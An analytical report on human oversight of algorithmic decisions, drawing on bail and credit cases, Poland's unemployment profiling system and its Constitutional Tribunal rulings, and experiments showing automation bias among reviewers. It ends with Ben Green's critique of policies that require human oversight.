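*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how human judges reason. It covers 22,361 bail cases in Harris County, Texas, in which 21 magistrates decided whether to release a defendant on a personal bond, without cash bail. The researchers looked for short decision rules that reproduced each magistrate's decisions, using facts such as age, pending cases and earlier revocations. After setting aside the cases that no good simple rule could explain, they found rules that matched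 at least 85 per cent of decisions for 17 of the magistrates. However, the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all cases, so a rule that always refused would have matched that share of decisions, which makes the result less impressive.

On similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A young defendant who asks for a human decision may therefore be judged by a magistrate's generalisation about young people.

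The cases set aside, which made up 2 to 33 per cent of decisions depending on the magistrate, support the other side. The researchers read the records of a sample, and every case involved a data or form error, charges outside the county that were missing from the dataset, or details the magistrate mentioned that were not in the database. So in some cases the magistrates took account of something no rule had provided for.

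*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) examines whether a rule that incorporated all relevant information would respect a person's right to be an exception. A human judge could add no facts to such a rule, and people could disagree only about what should count. Real databases are incomplete, so individual assessment is useful in practice because it lets a defendant introduce a fact that nobody anticipated. That requires a hearing and a person or system able to understand the new fact.

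### When group data help the applicant

Group data can also help an applicant. A Swedish-speaking woman with no credit history would have gained points with the Finnish lender because of how other women and Swedish speakers had behaved. If she were a student without income, an individual assessment might find nothing in her favour, and the lender could refuse her. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019) point out in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?* that banning gender from credit decisions does not necessarily benefit women.

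The third premise does not imply that her approval was wrong, because it concerns only disadvantages. But the points that helped her came from the same table as those that counted against the man, and a lender that had to stop using the table would have to stop using it for both. An applicant with a bad payment record might also prefer a score based on her neighbours.

The Wisconsin court allowed judges to use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Suppose two men deserve the same prison term, but only the one with the low score goes free. The other may object that he is in prison because of how people like him behaved. A judge can reply that he is serving the sentence he deserves, as long as prison is the normal sentence for the crime. If most offenders are diverted, a high score becomes the reason for imprisonment.

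### What kind of complaint it is

Part of the complaint is about accuracy. The Finnish man's income would probably have predicted his payments better than his address did. But in the opening example, the refused applicant still has an objection even though the estimate is right for her group. Even less of the complaint is about who decides, since a human judge sentenced Loomis and the Finnish tribunal would have accepted better software.

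Discrimination law comes closest to addressing this complaint, because it can forbid the use of a trait even when the trait predicts well. But it also covers different wrongs, such as the Dutch tax administration's use of nationality to choose whom to check, and it does not protect the Android owner. The complaint is therefore a separate one, that decision-makers should look at a person's own conduct and circumstances when they reasonably can. It does not support a general right not to be judged by statistics.

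Neither case enforced the demand in that independent form. In Finland, the demand helped to defeat a defence the company needed only because it had used protected traits. In Wisconsin, it limited the weight of a score but did not change Loomis's sentence. *Predicting Future Criminals* (Lu, 2025) describes American precedent on such tools as still fairly limited and *Loomis* as providing a foundational framework, though only at state level.

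Consumer credit law comes closer to a general duty, because it sets out what lenders must examine whether or not they have used a protected trait. Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA, describes the rules in its *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026). Amendments due to take effect in November 2026 specify more precisely what information lenders must use and require them to verify it. Lenders must also, as a rule, give written grounds for a refusal if the applicant asks. The regulator found that all the lenders it reviewed already used income data appropriately, but that some had never checked whether the criteria in their scoring models comply with equality law.

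## Whether human review changes the outcome

A court that orders a person to check a computed result expects that person to change it at least sometimes, but how often reviewers do so varies widely. Staff who check automated matches of air passengers reject about four in five, whereas officials in Polish job centres changed about six in every thousand of their program's classifications.

### The Polish job centres

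Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people from 2014 to 2019, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). The program used 24 questions and took the answers to eight of them from the person's registration. An official asked the other 16 in an interview and chose the closest answers from a fixed list. Each answer earned up to eight points towards two totals, distance from the labour market and readiness to work. Low education, long unemployment and not looking for work scored highest.

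The totals placed each person in one of three profiles. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* reports that about 2 per cent of people were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III. People in profile III lost access to most training and subsidies. They could join special programmes, but the Panoptykon Foundation's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016) reports that 38 per cent of local offices offered none.

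Officials could overrule the program. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that officials did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, although 49.3 per cent of them had used the option at least once. The figures come from a letter that the labour ministry sent to job centre directors in 2015, so they cover at most the system's first year and a half.

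The low rate of changes is unlikely to mean that the program was usually right, because a careful reviewer would have had plenty to correct. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their own assumptions instead of to the results of analysis.

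The working conditions explain the rate better. In 2014 each official had an average of 234 unemployed people to look after, and in December of that year the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. Officials could accept the computed profile without doing anything more, but to change it they had to write a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change.

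The ministry had also given officials the power to change results so that they could catch applicants who were gaming the questionnaire. In its handbook, the ministry told officials that they could use this power when a person's attitude did not match the answers given, but it did not mention mistakes by the program. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, applicants could ask for a new profile only if their situation had changed, so someone who thought the first result was wrong had no clear way to bring it to a reviewer.

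Officials influenced the results more than the figure of 0.58 per cent suggests. They could determine a profile before the program calculated anything, because they decided how to ask the questions and which answers to tick. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One official recorded homelessness as "too much competition" or as a lack of job-seeking skills, depending on what she thought the real problem was. Some officials made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. Niklas describes officials who adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted, and others who left the decision to the computer.

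So the human influence was considerable, but much of it was invisible and nobody could contest it. *How context matters*, a 2025 study of the Polish system, argues that researchers have concentrated on reviewers' mental limits and neglected their circumstances. It traces the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professional standards and technology. Records from 35 job centres surveyed in 2015 fit that view. Some centres changed profiles fairly often, while others of similar size almost never did.

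#### What the Constitutional Tribunal decided

The Polish ombudsman challenged the system in December 2016, and the Constitutional Tribunal ruled on 6 June 2018. In *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), the Tribunal objected that parliament had left the rules on profiling to a ministerial regulation, not that decisions were automated. Poland's constitution requires a statute to set out what information the state collects about people and how. The Tribunal therefore struck down the provision that authorised the regulation, with a 12-month delay.

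The judges unanimously rejected the ombudsman's other complaint, that people could not appeal against their profile. They reasoned that a profile was a step towards a decision about help, and that a person could contest it when challenging a later refusal. They cited a Poznań case in which an office had refused a woman a study grant because it had put her in profile III four months earlier. The administrative court there annulled the refusal in September 2016 and held that profiling must not be automated or rest on a single standard questionnaire. It told the officials to assess her needs and abilities as a whole.

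A year earlier, the same court had dealt with the opposite complaint, an objection to what a person had done with a man's words. The man refused to cooperate after an official matched his replies to the answers on the list. He wrote that the profile was not his because the answers were the official's. He lost, partly because a recording of the interview showed that he had repeatedly refused to answer.

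In a separate order issued the same day, *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt S 3/18* (2018), the Tribunal told parliament that the law did not make clear whether the computer's result bound the officials. Only the handbook allowed them to depart from it. The judges thought a statute had to settle this, since a fully automated result would need the safeguards that Article 22 of the GDPR requires.

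The government chose to abolish profiling. In its memorandum to the Sejm, the lower house, it cited the ruling and maintained that the adviser had always made the final decision. Flaszyńska (2020) adds that an evaluation in the job centres also influenced the choice. The Tribunal noted that nobody had complete, current figures on how often officials departed from the score, but its ruling did not depend on such figures. A court applying the SCHUFA judgment would have to find out how often officials did so, and a rate of 0.58 per cent would be strong evidence that the program determined the outcome.

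### What happens in experiments

Records from real systems seldom show which results were wrong, so they cannot show how many errors the reviewers missed. Researchers can measure this in experiments by planting the errors themselves.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether people in the Netherlands defer blindly to algorithms. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, with 605 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. A second study with 904 people confirmed this, but it also found that participants followed the advice more readily when it matched a stereotype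 about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third study, of 1,345 civil servants, did not find the stereotype effect. The researchers ran it soon after the childcare benefits scandal and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible but untested, because they had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. The studies also measure whether people trust algorithms more than experts, so they would not detect a reviewer who defers to both equally.

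Later experiments suggest that biased recommendations influence human decisions more strongly. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job applicants for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose applicants of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's applicants up to 90 per cent of the time. Some did so even when they rated the recommendations as poor.

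The applicants in this experiment were equally qualified, so no single choice to follow the AI looked like a mistake. The discrimination appeared only in the totals, as it did when Dutch officials checked the files that the risk model had selected.

In *Bias in the Loop*, a randomised experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested answers in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct the wrong suggestions they found accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. The Polish requirement to justify every change also made disagreeing more work, and the officials who faced it had far less time.

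Training is the usual remedy, but trained doctors can still be misled by errors in AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its output. All of them diagnosed six written cases with access to recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. The sample was small, and the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training helped.

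#### Why better programs are harder to review

The experiments with planted errors used faulty recommendations, and the chatbot in the Pakistani trial is now several generations old. Current models make fewer mistakes, but this does not make the reviewer's job easier. A reviewer improves accuracy only if she corrects more wrong results than she spoils right ones. If *e* is the share of the program's results that are wrong, *c* the share of those that she corrects, and *s* the share of right results that she wrongly changes, review helps only when

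*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

Suppose a program refuses 1,000 people and 100 of the refusals are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of these but also reverses 5 per cent of the 900 correct refusals, which is 45. There are now 115 wrong results instead of 100. If a better program makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 refusals, the same reviewer corrects 6 and reverses 49 correct refusals, leaving 63 wrong results instead of 20. To avoid adding errors to that program's results, she would have to be at least 49 times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a correct one.

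Reviewers may also try less hard when the program is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with worse AI.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

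Human decisions are sometimes more accurate than automated ones. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk score for a randomly chosen set of arrested people before deciding on bail. The score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following the score alone would have made them worse. In such a setting, the objection to an automated decision is partly about accuracy, and a human decision answers that part. But the Dane County judge heard and decided each case with the score as one more document, while most of the reviewers in this report's cases received a finished result and had to find a reason to reject it.

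### Green's argument against oversight rules

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green drew a general conclusion from earlier evidence of this sort in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight, among them Article 22. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
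2. The condition protects people only if overseers can detect and correct the algorithm's errors.
3. The evidence suggests that they usually cannot, even when a policy demands that their involvement be "meaningful".
4. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without making them safer.
5. They also let agencies and vendors pass the blame to the overseer when something goes wrong.

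The Polish memorandum illustrates the fourth step. The ministry's program had serious design faults, but the ministry could tell parliament that an adviser always made the final decision, which was true on paper. The fifth step is harder to find in Poland, where few people blamed individual advisers.

Green's argument depends heavily on its third premise, which critics can attack by pointing out that most review is badly set up. An official with 20 seconds a question and an incentive to agree is unlikely to review decisions well. Designers can give reviewers more time, facts that the program lacks, an explanation of the score and a way to disagree that takes no more effort than agreeing. The Austrian employment service had built in several of these features, and the passenger units show that reviewers can reject most of what they receive. But a match with a police record is probably easier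 to check than an estimate of someone's job prospects, because a reviewer can find out whether the passenger is the person in the record.

Green answers that if good design can make oversight work, an agency should have to show that its own design does before it uses the algorithm. He proposes that agencies justify both the algorithm and the form of oversight with evidence, and that the public then review and approve the plan. Defenders of human review can accept this demand. An agency could put files with known errors among the ordinary ones and count how many of the errors its reviewers catch. Such a test would have given the Austrian judges, who had to predict whether advisers would follow the program blindly, much better evidence than training plans and guidelines.

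### What remains of each objection

If the complaint is that the result was wrong, human review of every file is a weak remedy. A better program, or a check of its results across thousands of people, will usually remove more errors. Review on request is more promising because people who contest a result often have information that the program lacked, such as that the unpaid bill belongs to somebody else. Contested results are therefore probably wrong more often than results in general, and the reviewer receives the fact she needs to correct them. Such a review works best if the applicant has also received reasons for the result.

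The objection about process does not depend on how often the reviewer changes the result, because someone may reasonably want a chance to explain herself even if the answer stays the same. For this to be a hearing, the official must be able to record what she says. In Poland, a homeless man could tell the official why he had no work, but the program had no box for his explanation.

People who insist that a person should decide can also dismiss the error rates, because they want a human judgement even if it is no more accurate. The evidence is still a problem for them, because it concerns whether the reviewer exercises any judgement at all. A recruiter who picks the AI's favourites 90 per cent of the time believes that she is choosing. Deciding before she sees the AI's result would protect her judgement better, and it resembles the rule that Colombia's Constitutional Court applied to the judge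 in Cartagena. But it would also lose most of the time the software was meant to save.

A reviewer can also matter as someone who answers for the decision. The Polish rules worked against this, since an official had to give written reasons for departing from the score but not for accepting it. When the score put a woman in profile III, nobody had to explain in writing why she belonged there. To make someone answer for these decisions, the office would have had to require reasons in those cases too and allow more than five minutes for them.
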